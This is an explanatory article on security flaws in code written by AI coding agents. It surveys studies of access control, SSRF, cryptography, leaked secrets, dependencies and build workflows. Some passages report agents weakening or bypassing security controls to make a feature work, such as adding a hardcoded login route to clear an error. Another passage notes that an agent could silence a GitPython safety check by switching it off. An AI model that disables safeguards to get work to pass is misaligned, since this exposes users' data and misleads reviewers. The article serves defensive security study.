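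The results reflect how people delegate more than how agents perform in general. The 90% threshold limits the sample to projects whose owners handed over almost everything, and all of them have public code. A company that reviews agents' work in a private project could have far fewer flaws. There is also no matching sample of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues report broken access control in 64% of applications and cite OWASP's figure of 3.74%, but they warn that the methods are too different for a direct comparison.

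### How the gaps arise

Deng and colleagues also read the code and commit history behind each flaw to find its cause. In 658 cases (55.5%), the agent had broken a security rule that the feature needed but nobody had asked for. Most of these cases involved access control or injection, in which untrusted input runs as a command or as code, and tickets tend to leave out the rules for both.

Another 110 flaws arose because the agent protected one part of an application but not others. In one project, it wrote a check for access keys and applied it to a new group of addresses, but left eleven older addresses open. A reviewer of that pull request would have seen a correct new check, and would have had to look at the unchanged code to find the addresses it didn't cover.

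In 100 cases, a security control was weakened or bypassed because it interfered with a feature. One application's login service was returning an error, and the solution was to add a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code. This removed the error, as the user had wanted. Another 50 flaws were temporary measures that became permanent. One login function had a comment saying that password verification should be added once the database could store passwords, but the application went online and signed people in without checking any password.

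These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, since a commit history records what changed but seldom why. However, the two researchers who assigned the labels agreed well, and many of the cases need little interpretation. For example, the comment about the missing password check is still in the code.

### Thirty pull requests, one at a time

Deng and colleagues studied finished applications, while DryRun Security, which sells an AI code-review tool, checked code during development. It asked three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to build two applications through a series of pull requests, and scanned each one as it came in. The specifications were realistic and contained no security guidance. One application tracked children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a multiplayer racing game. According to Help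 Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%) contained at least one flaw.

Broken access control was the most widespread problem and appeared in both applications from all three agents. Most cases were missing login checks on operations that delete data or are otherwise sensitive. In the game, every agent wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but never connected it to the WebSocket, a channel that stays open between browser and server during live play. Someone who searched the code for a login check would have found a correct one, even though it didn't protect the WebSocket.

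The agents also made mistakes in login itself. Each agent's version of the family application let users sign in with an account from another service. Every version lacked a value that ties that service's reply to the browser that started the login, and every version linked accounts insecurely. In the game, the pull request that added player login and saved games was the riskiest task for all three agents. It introduced the largest cluster of flaws, and most of the high-severity findings in the game's final scans traced back to design choices made in that pull request. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether to delegate a login ticket.

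The 87% figure deserves less weight. DryRun used its own product to find the flaws, and it counted a pull request among the 26 if it had even one flaw of any kind. Scans during development raised 143 issues, but the final versions of the six codebases contained 53 in total, and the family application had nine before the agents began. Later pull requests also built on the mistakes of earlier ones, so they weren't independent. Help Net Security reports that Claude's final version of the game still had an unprotected destructive operation from its first pull request and a missing record check from its second.

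### Why Xint found fewer record-level flaws

*The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026), a study from Theori's security-testing platform Xint, appears to contradict all this. It found far fewer missing record checks in AI-built applications than the researchers had expected. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications. Some were link shorteners made from a careful specification, and the rest were message boards made from a casual request. Xint confirmed 196 flaws, of which only 22 (11%) were failures of authorization, the class that includes missing record checks. The models consistently added the right check in straightforward cases, such as stopping one user from editing another's post.

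Size is one likely reason for the difference. Xint also scanned a large real application, a version of the Korean message-board software Gnuboard that AI had restructured to make it more secure. Of the 238 flaws, 66 (28%) were authorization failures. For example, someone who managed one board could also edit a board she didn't manage. Xint suggests that an ownership check is easy when one rule in one place is enough, but that a few places get missed when the rule spans hundreds of addresses and depends on who is asking and on the state of the record. This agrees with what Tenzai saw as permission rules became more complex. But this is only one large application, and AI reworked it instead of building it from scratch, so size may not be the whole explanation.

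Much of the remaining difference comes from how the studies classify flaws. More than a third of the flaws in Xint's small applications (71 of 196) were missing limits on costly or repeated requests, which let an outsider overload a server. The OWASP categories that Deng and colleagues used have no separate class for these, and leaving them out raises Xint's 11% to 18%. OWASP's access-control category also includes several problems that Xint lists under a separate heading, which had ten findings in the small applications. Adding those ten brings the share to about 26%, close to the 28.58% in the live applications. The comparison is rough because the categories don't match exactly, but the two percentages conflict far less than they seem to.

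However, shares don't measure how often a flaw occurs, and Xint found fewer of these flaws per application. Its small applications averaged 0.8 authorization flaws each, or 1.2 with the wider heading, compared with 1.7 access-control flaws in the live applications. This is roughly what one would expect, since simple applications have fewer records to protect and fewer kinds of user.

The studies also differ in their standard of proof. Xint used its own scanner, and its report describes the 434 findings in one place as proven exploitable and in another as verified but "not exploit-proven". SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* used the stronger description. Deng and colleagues tested their findings against live sites, so their count is firmer. The studies suggest that an agent would probably correctly implement the shop's simple rule that customers see their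 own invoices. It would be more likely to make mistakes once club treasurers, warehouse staff and several branches each had their own permissions.

### Lovable: a working login page in front of an open database

Two vulnerabilities made public in 2025 show these problems in real software. Matt Palmer found one of them on 20 March 2025, in applications built with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) explains that these applications run mainly in the visitor's browser and rely on outside services for login and data storage. The browser sends requests directly to the database, along with a key that identifies the application. Every visitor receives this key, so it can't keep anyone out, and only the database's row-level rules protect the data.

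Many applications went online with access rules that didn't match their owners' intentions. According to Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), people who had never signed in could read personal data and credentials, and in some projects they could also write to the database. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* reports more than 170 exposed applications. An owner who tested her application by signing in and looking around would have seen nothing wrong, because the pages showed each user the right things. But the pages only controlled what appeared on the screen, and anyone could get the rest by querying the database directly.

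Lovable released a security scan on 24 April, while Palmer's 45-day disclosure period was still running. Superblocks, which also sells software for building applications, points out that the scan checked whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule kept anyone out. A rule that let everybody read everything would have passed. Checking whether a rule kept the right people out would have required information about who was supposed to read each table, which only the owner could have supplied.

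The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Lovable disputes the record on the ground that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The same ground appears in the US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*. That may be a sound reading of the contract, but in practice it left the database rules to people who had chosen Lovable so that they wouldn't have to deal with databases.

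### Cloudflare: an expert who knew the rule

Lack of expertise can't explain the other case. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, publishes a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Cloudflare's engineers wrote the library largely with Claude and reviewed the output.

In an OAuth login, the application sends the user to the service along with a return address. Once the user agrees, the service sends the browser back to that address with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token. Applications register their return addresses in advance, and the service has to check the address against the registered list when the user arrives and again when the application submits the code.

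Cloudflare's library made the comparison only at the exchange, as Wiz's *CVE-2025-4143* explains. By then the code has already gone to the return address, so the check comes too late if that address belongs to someone else. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) calls the missing earlier comparison "the much more important check" and its omission a well-known, basic mistake. An attacker could use the flaw only in certain circumstances, and OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025) rates it medium, at 6.0 out of 10.

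The rule is in the published standard, and the library's author knew it. According to a note in the OpenCVE record, he had "thought about it a lot while designing the library" and then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. The note doesn't make clear whether he asked for the check and Claude left it out, or whether he never asked for it. Either way, a specialist reviewed the code for security problems and didn't notice that a line he considered essential was missing. The check at the exchange may have made the omission easier to miss, because anyone looking at whether the library compared return addresses would have found code that did.

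People made this mistake long before coding agents existed, and a single case can't show whether Claude made it more likely. A short security test would probably have caught it by starting a login with an unregistered return address and checking that the library rejected it. Anyone could have written that test from the standard, but to write one for the shop's invoices, somebody would first have to ask the owner who is allowed to see them.

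## What happens when an agent adds a new entry point or extension point?

When an agent adds an entry point or extension point to a program, it usually handles the permitted uses correctly. The risk is in the uses the program should refuse, which the feature request seldom mentions. In one test, five agents each built the same small feature for fetching web addresses, and all five versions had the same serious flaw.

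### Counting the ways in

In the early 2000s, Michael Howard of Microsoft looked for a way to compare the security of successive versions of Windows. People usually counted the bugs in the code or the published security notices. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, explain why neither count is good enough. A bug count leaves out bugs nobody has found, perhaps including the one an attacker will use. A count of notices ignores how a particular computer is set up, such as whether a risky feature is switched on.

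Howard counted opportunities for attack instead. He listed 17 features of Windows that attackers were likely to use, such as open network sockets, dynamic web pages and an enabled guest account, and combined them into a score for each version. The later paper added three more. By this measure, turning on Microsoft's web server raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 dramatically but that of Windows Server 2003 only slightly. Howard and Pincus both worked at Microsoft, and its newest product came out best. The paper says only that the scores fit anecdotal evidence.

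The score is relative, so it can show that one version offers more opportunities than another, but not that either is secure. This suits a pull request, where the useful comparison is between the program before and after the merge.

### The bicycle shop before and after

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, of Carnegie Mellon University, developed the idea into a formula that covers methods, channels and data items. Methods are the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send it out. Channels are the connections that carry the data, and data items are stored things that outsiders can influence, such as files. As OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* (2015) explains, the measure weights each element by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of reaching it:

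attack surface = (Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items)

Manadhata and Wing estimate the damage an attacker could do through a method from the privileges it runs with, and the effort from the access rights the attacker needs to call it. Code that runs with administrator privileges and accepts requests from anyone on the internet therefore has the highest ratio of damage to effort.

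Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop wants customers to be able to add a photo to a product review by pasting its web address, as well as by uploading a file. The shop's server will fetch the photo. The numbers in the table below are invented. Damage runs from 1 to 5, and effort is 1 for something open to anyone, 2 if it needs a customer account and 5 if it needs a staff account.

| Element | Type | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
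|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | Method | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign-in form | Method | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Photo upload | Method | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Invoice download | Method | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Refund page | Method | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Connections from visitors' browsers | Channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uploaded photographs | Data item | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New: photo import | Method | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| New: connection from the server to an address the customer chose | Channel | 4 | 2 | 2 |
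| New: fetched photographs | Data item | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The change raises the totals from 8 to 10 for methods, from 1 to 3 for channels and from 1 to 2 for data items. The import gets a damage score of 4, twice that of the upload, because the server is inside the shop's network and may be able to reach the order database and other machines that nobody can reach from the internet. Before anyone writes code, the owner could decide to let only staff import photographs, which would raise the effort from 2 to 5 and make the new totals 8.8, 1.8 and 1.4.

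The formula has two weaknesses for this purpose. It measures exposure, so the totals are the same whether the agent writes the import well or badly. It also adds up elements as if they were interchangeable. Ten new search filters, each with a ratio of 1, would raise the total for methods from 8 to 18, a much bigger increase than the import causes. Yet they would add little danger if they all worked like the existing search box.

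### Has the change opened something of a new kind?

OWASP avoids the second weakness by grouping entry points that have the same purpose, design and technology. Adding another field to an existing form slightly enlarges the attack surface but doesn't meaningfully change the risk. A new API or file upload carries different risks, so the developer has to work out whether it fits an existing group and whether the existing protections apply to it. Anything that fits no group needs a more thorough assessment. OWASP suggests developers ask what has changed, what they are doing differently and what holes they could have opened.

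The photo import gives customers another way to add a picture, which answers the first question. A reviewer who stopped there would probably approve it, because it sounds similar to what customers can already do. The answer to the second question is that the shop's server now connects to places that customers choose, which it has never done before. The existing upload protections, such as a limit on file size, are still useful but don't restrict where the server connects. The vulnerability to look for is therefore a connection to somewhere the customer shouldn't be able to reach.

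Asking whether existing protections apply would also have exposed the unprotected WebSocket in DryRun's racing game. OWASP pays particular attention to entry points that allow anonymous access and to functions for highly privileged administrators. It also counts old versions and unused features left in place as part of the attack surface.

A team can't always tell from the ticket that a task will add a new entry point. The second login route that Deng and colleagues found was one, but it began as a fix for a login error.

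### What makes an extension point different

The invoice page has few enough cases that an agent can write a test for every combination once the owner has stated the rule. A visitor is anonymous, a customer or a member of staff, and the invoice either belongs to her or doesn't. But an extension point accepts inputs or behaviour that its author can't list in advance, such as the addresses customers might paste into the photo import or the programs outside developers might submit as plug-ins, so its safety depends on what it refuses.

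The model of vulnerabilities in Howard and colleagues makes this more precise. They take the set of everything a program can actually do and subtract the set of everything it was meant to do:

vulnerabilities = actual behaviour − intended behaviour

Their example is a program that should process text of up to 512 characters and report an error for anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, the program still handles all permitted text correctly, and its only flaw is that it doesn't reject longer text. Functional tests cover only the intended behaviour, and an extension point can allow a very large range of other behaviour.

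Howard and colleagues also single out data that some part of the system will run or interpret. That part could be a browser or a database or, less obviously, an add-on library or web handler that runs in the same process as the application. For the shop, a plug-in is data of this kind.

The simplest defence is to make the list finite again, for example by accepting photographs only from three named picture-hosting sites. The import is then much closer to an ordinary feature, because the code can refuse every other site without recognising what is wrong with it. However, customers who keep their pictures elsewhere can't use it, and an agent told to let customers import photographs "from any website" can't choose this defence without disobeying the request.

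### Six common extension points

The flaws that typically arise depend on what the program accepts.

| Extension point | What other people supply | Typical class of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in loader | Code | Untrusted code runs with the program's permissions (CWE-829) |
| Webhook | An address to notify, or an incoming notice | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), or an unverified sender (CWE-345) |
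| User-written template | Text with gaps for the program to fill in | Template injection (CWE-1336) |
| Address fetcher | An address to read from | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) |
| File import | A file that the program must interpret | Path traversal (CWE-22) or unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) |
| Command wrapper | Settings for another program | Command injection (CWE-78) or argument injection (CWE-88) |

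A plug-in loader is the hardest to secure by inspecting its input, because no check can reliably tell harmless code from harmful code. The shop has to limit who may install plug-ins and what plug-ins can access when they run. An agent asked only to "load plug-ins from this folder" has no reason to add either limit.

The shop can both send and receive messages through webhooks. To notify its accountant of a new order, it connects to an address that someone else entered, which carries the same risk as the photo import. When a payment company notifies the shop that a customer has paid, the shop has to verify that the notice came from that company, but code without this check would still handle every genuine notice correctly.

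The owner might let each branch write its own template for order confirmations, with a placeholder for the customer's name. Some template systems can also evaluate expressions in the text. If the shop runs a branch's text through one of these systems, whoever writes it may be able to read data or run operations unrelated to the confirmation. A safer design offers a fixed set of placeholders and treats everything else as plain text.

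File imports carry risks that are easy to miss because people think of a file as something to store. If a supplier's price list arrives as an archive, for example, the file names inside it can determine where the shop writes the contents. In path traversal, those names lead outside the intended folder. Unsafe deserialization affects formats from which a program rebuilds its own internal objects, because rebuilding them can run code.

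A command wrapper passes a user's input to a separate program, such as one that resizes photographs. Command injection occurs when part of that input runs as a command. Deng and colleagues found such a flaw in a live health-care platform that gave an outsider full control of the server.

### Five agents and a link preview

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is the typical flaw of an address fetcher. An attacker gives the server an address that he can't reach himself, and the server requests it from inside the network. In the shop, the target might be an internal page that has no login because only staff computers were supposed to reach it.

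In December 2025, Tenzai, the start-up whose shopping-site code let anonymous visitors delete products, tested Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin for this flaw. Each agent built a shopping site, a forum and a file server, according to xhack-net's *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*, a blog summary of Tenzai's own account. According to the AppSec Day Israel summary, Tenzai ran three static scanners on the 15 programs, attacked the running applications with its own hacking agent and Claude Code, and had people verify every finding.

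The 15 applications had 69 flaws in total, or 4.6 each, although the talk summary gives 70. Codex, Cursor and Replit had 13 each, Devin had 14 and Claude Code had 16. Claude Code also had the most critical flaws, and Cursor and Replit had no critical ones. With only three applications per agent, the totals are too close to rank the agents. Tenzai's researcher Ori David drew the same conclusion in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, telling Holmes and McLaughlin that "we don't really have a winner".

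The results varied far more by type of flaw. None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, but all five agents introduced SSRF when they built a feature that previews any link a user posts. SecurityWeek reports that Tenzai included this feature as a deliberate pitfall. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary tickets carry the same risk.

The sample is also small, at five failures from five agents. Even if the agents count as independent trials, the result is compatible at the usual 95% level with any true failure rate above about 55%. It supports the claim that most agents of that period would have got this feature wrong, but not that every agent always would. All the agents used their default models from late 2025. Newer models have written secure code more often on SusVibes, but the scores on Endor Labs' leaderboard don't show results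 for address fetchers separately.

Tenzai sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits from a finding that every coding agent needs testing. To its credit, it also reported finding no SQL injection or cross-site scripting, which a company that only wanted alarming results could have left out.

### Does a standard remedy make the difference?

Tenzai's explanation is that agents do well when a class of flaw has "well defined built-in protections" and struggle when no generic solution exists. For SQL injection, the agents consistently used parameterized queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. For cross-site scripting, the agents' own code often didn't clean up the input at all, but they properly used frontend frameworks (toolkits for building web pages), which prevented the text from running as code.

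SSRF fits the second half of the explanation because which connections a server should refuse depends on what the feature is for. A link preview on a public forum should never connect to the forum's internal machines, but a company's internal monitoring tool may exist to contact such machines. Once someone has settled the rule, the code still has to apply it to the machine the server connects to, including after a redirect, and not just to the URL the user typed.

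Other results from the same test don't fit so well, as the table shows.

| Flaw | Is there a well-known remedy? | Does the usual way of writing the feature include it? | Tenzai's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes | Yes | None exploitable |
| Cross-site scripting | Yes | Yes, with a suitable framework | None exploitable |
| Cross-site request forgery | Yes | Often not | No working protection in 15 applications |
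| Unlimited login attempts | Yes | No | Only one of 15 applications had a limit, which Tenzai bypassed |
| Negative order quantities | Yes, a one-line check | No | Four of five agents allowed them |
| SSRF | In part | No | All five agents introduced it |

In cross-site request forgery, another website causes a signed-in visitor's browser to send a request that the visitor didn't intend. Developers have known the remedy for years, and it hardly varies between applications. The same is true of limits on login attempts. Having a standard remedy wasn't enough for the agents to do well on both. According to xhack-net, two applications attempted to protect against cross-site request forgery, and both attempts failed.

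Four agents accepted orders for negative quantities, and three accepted products with a negative price. Catching the negative orders also required no obscure context, because every shopper knows that the quantity must be at least one. xhack-net's breakdown lists Claude Code among the agents that allowed negative quantities, but it isn't listed among those that allowed negative prices, so it seems to have rejected negative values for price but not for quantity.

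Tenzai's results better fit a narrower claim, that agents avoid a flaw when the usual way of writing the feature already prevents it. They are much less reliable when the feature needs a separate check, even a simple and well-known one. If this is right, an address fetcher is risky to delegate to an agent because the shortest code that works will fetch any address. The right check also depends on context, so the mistake is harder to correct with one general rule.

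Deng and colleagues found 199 injection flaws in their 200 live applications, a serious counterexample to the reassuring half of either claim. At least one such flaw appeared in 54% of the applications, and about 74% of the flaws were critical or high in severity. If Tenzai's 15 applications had been drawn at random from such a population, the chance that all 15 had no injection flaw would have been less than one in 100,000.

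The results differ partly because the larger study's injection category covers any untrusted input that reaches a sensitive operation, such as a command, while Tenzai's clean result covers only SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The development process probably matters too. Tenzai prescribed the technology and had each agent build from one fixed specification. The live applications came from many owners with different tools, and most projects in the wider collection had gone through at least 25 commits.

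A built-in protection works only for code that goes through it. If an agent later adds a feature that assembles a database command by hand, the parameterized queries elsewhere in the program don't protect it. Deng and colleagues list injection among the flaws that often arise when an agent applies a protection in one place and omits it in another. Almost half of the injection flaws (95 of 199) were in frontend code, where Tenzai's agents had been safe because they used the frameworks properly. A team can therefore rely to some extent on a framework with good defaults, as long as the team checks whether a new entry point bypasses them.

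### A cloning method that must say no

One SusVibes task shows how small the difference between a working extension point and a safe one may be. The agent has to add a method to GitPython, a library that Python programs use to run git, which records the history of a software project. The method clones a repository, copying a project and its history from a given address to a local folder. It is a command wrapper because it collects the caller's settings and starts git with them.

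Many of git's options for cloning are harmless, such as the one that limits how much of the history to copy, but some can make git start another program. Suppose a web service uses GitPython to import customers' projects and passes on options that the customers supply. A customer who could set one of the dangerous options might be able to run a program of their choice on the service's computer, with whatever access the service has, perhaps including access to other customers' projects.

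In the example that Zhao and colleagues use to introduce their benchmark, the solution can't pass the security tests without a function called check_unsafe_options, which examines the options before git starts and rejects the dangerous ones. The check protects the computer that runs the application and everything the application can reach there. The copied repository is the same with or without the check, so a functional test that clones a project and compares the files will pass either way.

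The usual remedy for command injection, passing each setting to git as a separate argument, doesn't block dangerous git options. It prevents an attacker from inserting a second command, and an agent may well do it because it is the normal way to start a program from Python. But a dangerous option is still a valid git option in a well-formed call. To reject it, the agent has to know what git does with that option, which isn't in the Python code.

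Refusing every option would be safe but would make the method much less useful. Some programs choose their own options, with no outside influence, and have good reasons to use the ones that the check blocks. GitPython therefore blocks those options by default but lets the calling programmer switch the check off. Anyone who later writes code that uses the method must decide whether to do so. If an agent gets the resulting error while working on another ticket, it can make the error disappear by switching off the check.

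Success with one extension point also doesn't reliably predict success with the next. Zhao and colleagues found that models and agent programs differed in which classes of flaw they guarded against. An agent that writes a safe file importer may still write a command wrapper that accepts any command.

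## What goes wrong with cryptography, secrets, dependencies and build settings?

A small mistake with cryptography, secrets, dependencies or build settings can do harm far from the lines an agent edited. Weak cryptography works normally until someone attacks it, and deleting a leaked key does not undo the leak. A dependency brings other people's code into the program, and a build workflow runs with the project's permissions. Current models still often choose poor cryptographic settings and outdated packages. But in the one study that traced real leaked keys to their source, people had introduced most of them.

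### A password hasher that got weaker

The bicycle shop should store a hash of Ana's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. When Ana signs in, the shop hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored value. Thieves who copy the database have to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. MD5 and SHA-256 are fast general-purpose hash functions, so thieves can try enormous numbers of guesses. Argon2 is a hash function for passwords that deliberately takes a lot of time and memory to hash each guess.

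Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) had language models resolve real GitHub issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of past problems in Python projects. One issue asked for better password hashing in a project that already had a hasher based on Argon2. Instead of strengthening that hasher, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote a new, weaker one that used SHA-256. Its function for checking passwords also compared an MD5 hash of the typed password with a stored value.

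A functional test for password hashing checks that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't. It doesn't measure how quickly thieves could guess passwords from stolen hashes, so weak hashing can pass. The weakness causes harm only if the hashes leak, perhaps years later and through an unrelated flaw. Fixing the code then doesn't protect the hashes already stolen.

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and wrote its answer in a single response, without an agent's tools, so the example doesn't show how often current agents make this mistake. Sajadi and colleagues also tested a newer small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on part of the benchmark, and the kinds of flaw they list for it don't include weak cryptography.

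### Cryptographic mistakes by newer models

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 on writing short Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data or opening a secure connection. Each model made 1,080 attempts. Of the 1,019 GPT-5.5 programs that compiled and used the required Java functions, 373 (36.6%) misused a security function in at least one known way, compared with 58.5% of such programs from Llama 3.3. The tasks came from an earlier study, which found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs.

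GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes with digital signatures, random numbers or public-key encryption. It had much more trouble storing keys, deriving them from passwords and setting up secure connections. These tasks involve choices that people seldom specify in their requests. For example, a program that turns a password into an encryption key should repeat the calculation many times and add a salt, which is a random value that makes the same password produce different keys. A program with a fixed salt and too few repetitions still encrypts and decrypts files correctly.

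The model could avoid these mistakes when the prompt described them. When Lu and colleagues added descriptions of known misuses to the prompt, they detected no misuses in GPT-5.5's 1,016 valid programs. They took the descriptions from the same list they used to check the programs, so the result doesn't show that the model would avoid other mistakes.

Models pass 87.4% of Veracode's checks for weak cryptography. That looks much better than GPT-5.5's result, but the two tests probably measure different things. Choosing a sound algorithm has a standard answer, but GPT-5.5 made most of its mistakes in tasks that also required it to handle secrets and choose settings.

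Lu and colleagues turned GPT-5.5's reasoning off and gave it no chance to run or revise its code, so the 36.6% also isn't an estimate for coding agents. An agent could run and revise its code, although running the program wouldn't reveal a fixed salt.

People make these mistakes too. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites an older study in which 88% of 11,748 Android applications misused at least one cryptographic function. A whole application has many more chances to go wrong than one short program, so the percentages aren't comparable. The closest comparison is Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which searched agents' and people's pull requests for risky patterns. Weak cryptography was not significantly more common in the agents' code, but the counts were small and the data end in July 2025.

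In a more recent case, even mathematical proof didn't catch an agent's mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software along with formal proofs that the code met its specification. One agent swapped two fields when calculating the keys for an SSH connection, a standard way to log in to a remote computer. The specification didn't include the order of the fields, so every proof passed. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed. The mistake showed up only because both programs had to compute the same keys. The shop's password hashes don't have to match anyone else's, so a poor choice there wouldn't cause a failure like this.

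### Keys that outlive their deletion

The shop's server needs a secret key to request refunds from its payment company. If someone commits that key with the code, deleting the line later leaves it in the project's history and in every existing copy, because Git keeps earlier versions. A code change can't cancel the key, so the shop has to get the payment company to do that and issue a new one.

Kraishan found patterns that look like passwords or keys in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 3.3%, but that is only about eight of 241 pull requests. Its typical pull request was also more than nine times as long as a person's, which left more room for such a pattern.

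These matches are security smells, patterns in code that often accompany a security problem. A smell is weaker evidence than a proven flaw because nobody has shown that an outsider could exploit it. A line that sets a password to "changeme" is a smell whether the password protects the shop's live database or appears in an example that nobody runs. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, tested suspected flaws on live sites before counting them.

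In July 2026, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala also studied smells, in *Trust but Verify?*, using 4,022 agent pull requests that changed high-risk files such as build settings, cloud configuration and shell scripts. Two language models labelled the added lines and flagged 8,701 smells, with at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests. The study's poster gives the counts by category.

| Category | Example | Smells | Share |
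|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain integrity | An outside package or build step without a fixed version | 7,160 | 82.3% |
| Excess privilege | A program that runs as administrator | 835 | 9.6% |
| Secrets and identity | A key written into a file | 294 | 3.4% |
| Missing hardening | Debug mode left on | 163 | 1.9% |
| Open network access | A service that accepts connections from anywhere | 153 | 1.8% |
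| Unencrypted connections | A web address without encryption | 96 | 1.1% |

The 38.9% figure covers only pull requests that touch high-risk files, so the rate for all agent work is probably much lower, and there is no comparable figure for people. The labels are fairly reliable. When the researchers compared them with human judgements on 376 changes, about nine in ten of the flagged smells were correct, and the models had found about three-quarters of those that people found. But a correctly identified smell isn't necessarily dangerous. Hard-coded credentials made up 99.6% of the smells rated critical, so the huge supply-chain category contributed almost none of them.

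The researchers examined 272 secret-related smells, of which only 74 (27.2%) were genuine, working credentials. People had introduced 50 of those 74 (67.6%) and agents the other 24, even though agents had opened the pull requests.

The percentages don't account for how much code people and agents each wrote, so they don't show that people are more careless per line. A simpler explanation is that people have the real keys, while an agent that has never seen the shop's payment key can only write a placeholder. If that is right, giving an agent real keys would remove part of its advantage.

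Reviewers and security tools reported only 14 of the 74 genuine secrets. Sakib and colleagues label the other 60 "silently removed" in a chart on their poster, so somebody may have noticed some of them and deleted them without leaving a comment. The deleted secrets could still be in the projects' histories.

### Other people's code

A dependency is an outside package that a program uses. Its code normally runs with the same permissions as the program, and it often needs other packages too. One new line in the shop's dependency list can therefore add thousands of lines of code that don't appear in the pull request.

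*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in public pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A repaired version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The nearest safe version was a new major release, which may require changes to the rest of the program, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of people's.

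Overall, the agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people's introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't matched. People's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, while agents' averaged fewer than two, so the two groups evidently did different work. People's choices included a larger share of critical vulnerabilities.

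Newer agents still rely on memory for some version numbers. In November 2026, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (*YUL*, 2026) gave 60 small tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. No task mentioned a dependency, and each agent attempted every task three times. In the runs where Opus chose the expected package, its version declaration excluded the latest release 29% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek was 39%.

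| Source of the package | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek, because for Python and JavaScript the agents mostly used install commands that look up the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version labels from memory. One label pointed to version 4 of a common build step when version 7 was current.

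An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues, but neglected systems may also have other problems that contribute to this. Some of the outdated choices were deliberate, such as an older Kotlin release for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. And the newest release isn't always the safest, which is why some projects wait a few days before adopting one.

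Still, this mistake is easier to correct than a missing access rule, because the correct version is listed in a public registry. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that looks up each version and blocks the agent's edit if the version is stale. With this tool, 93% of the stale Opus runs and 96% of the stale DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

Models also invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of nonexistent packages. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore hardly improved, though the open model in the new study has caught up with them.

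An install command for an invented package name normally fails, but if somebody has since registered that name, the command fetches that person's code. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent that tries to install a missing package will usually see the error and can correct the name, so agents' finished work probably contains fewer invented names.

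### Build workflows and cloud permissions

A build workflow is a file in the repository that lists commands for a service such as GitHub Actions to run when, for example, someone opens a pull request. The commands run on a build machine, and *GitInject* (2026) explains that they can have a token that gives access to the repository. The shop's workflow might also hold the password for publishing new versions of the website. A one-line edit to this file can therefore give an outsider's code control over the whole shop without changing the program customers use.

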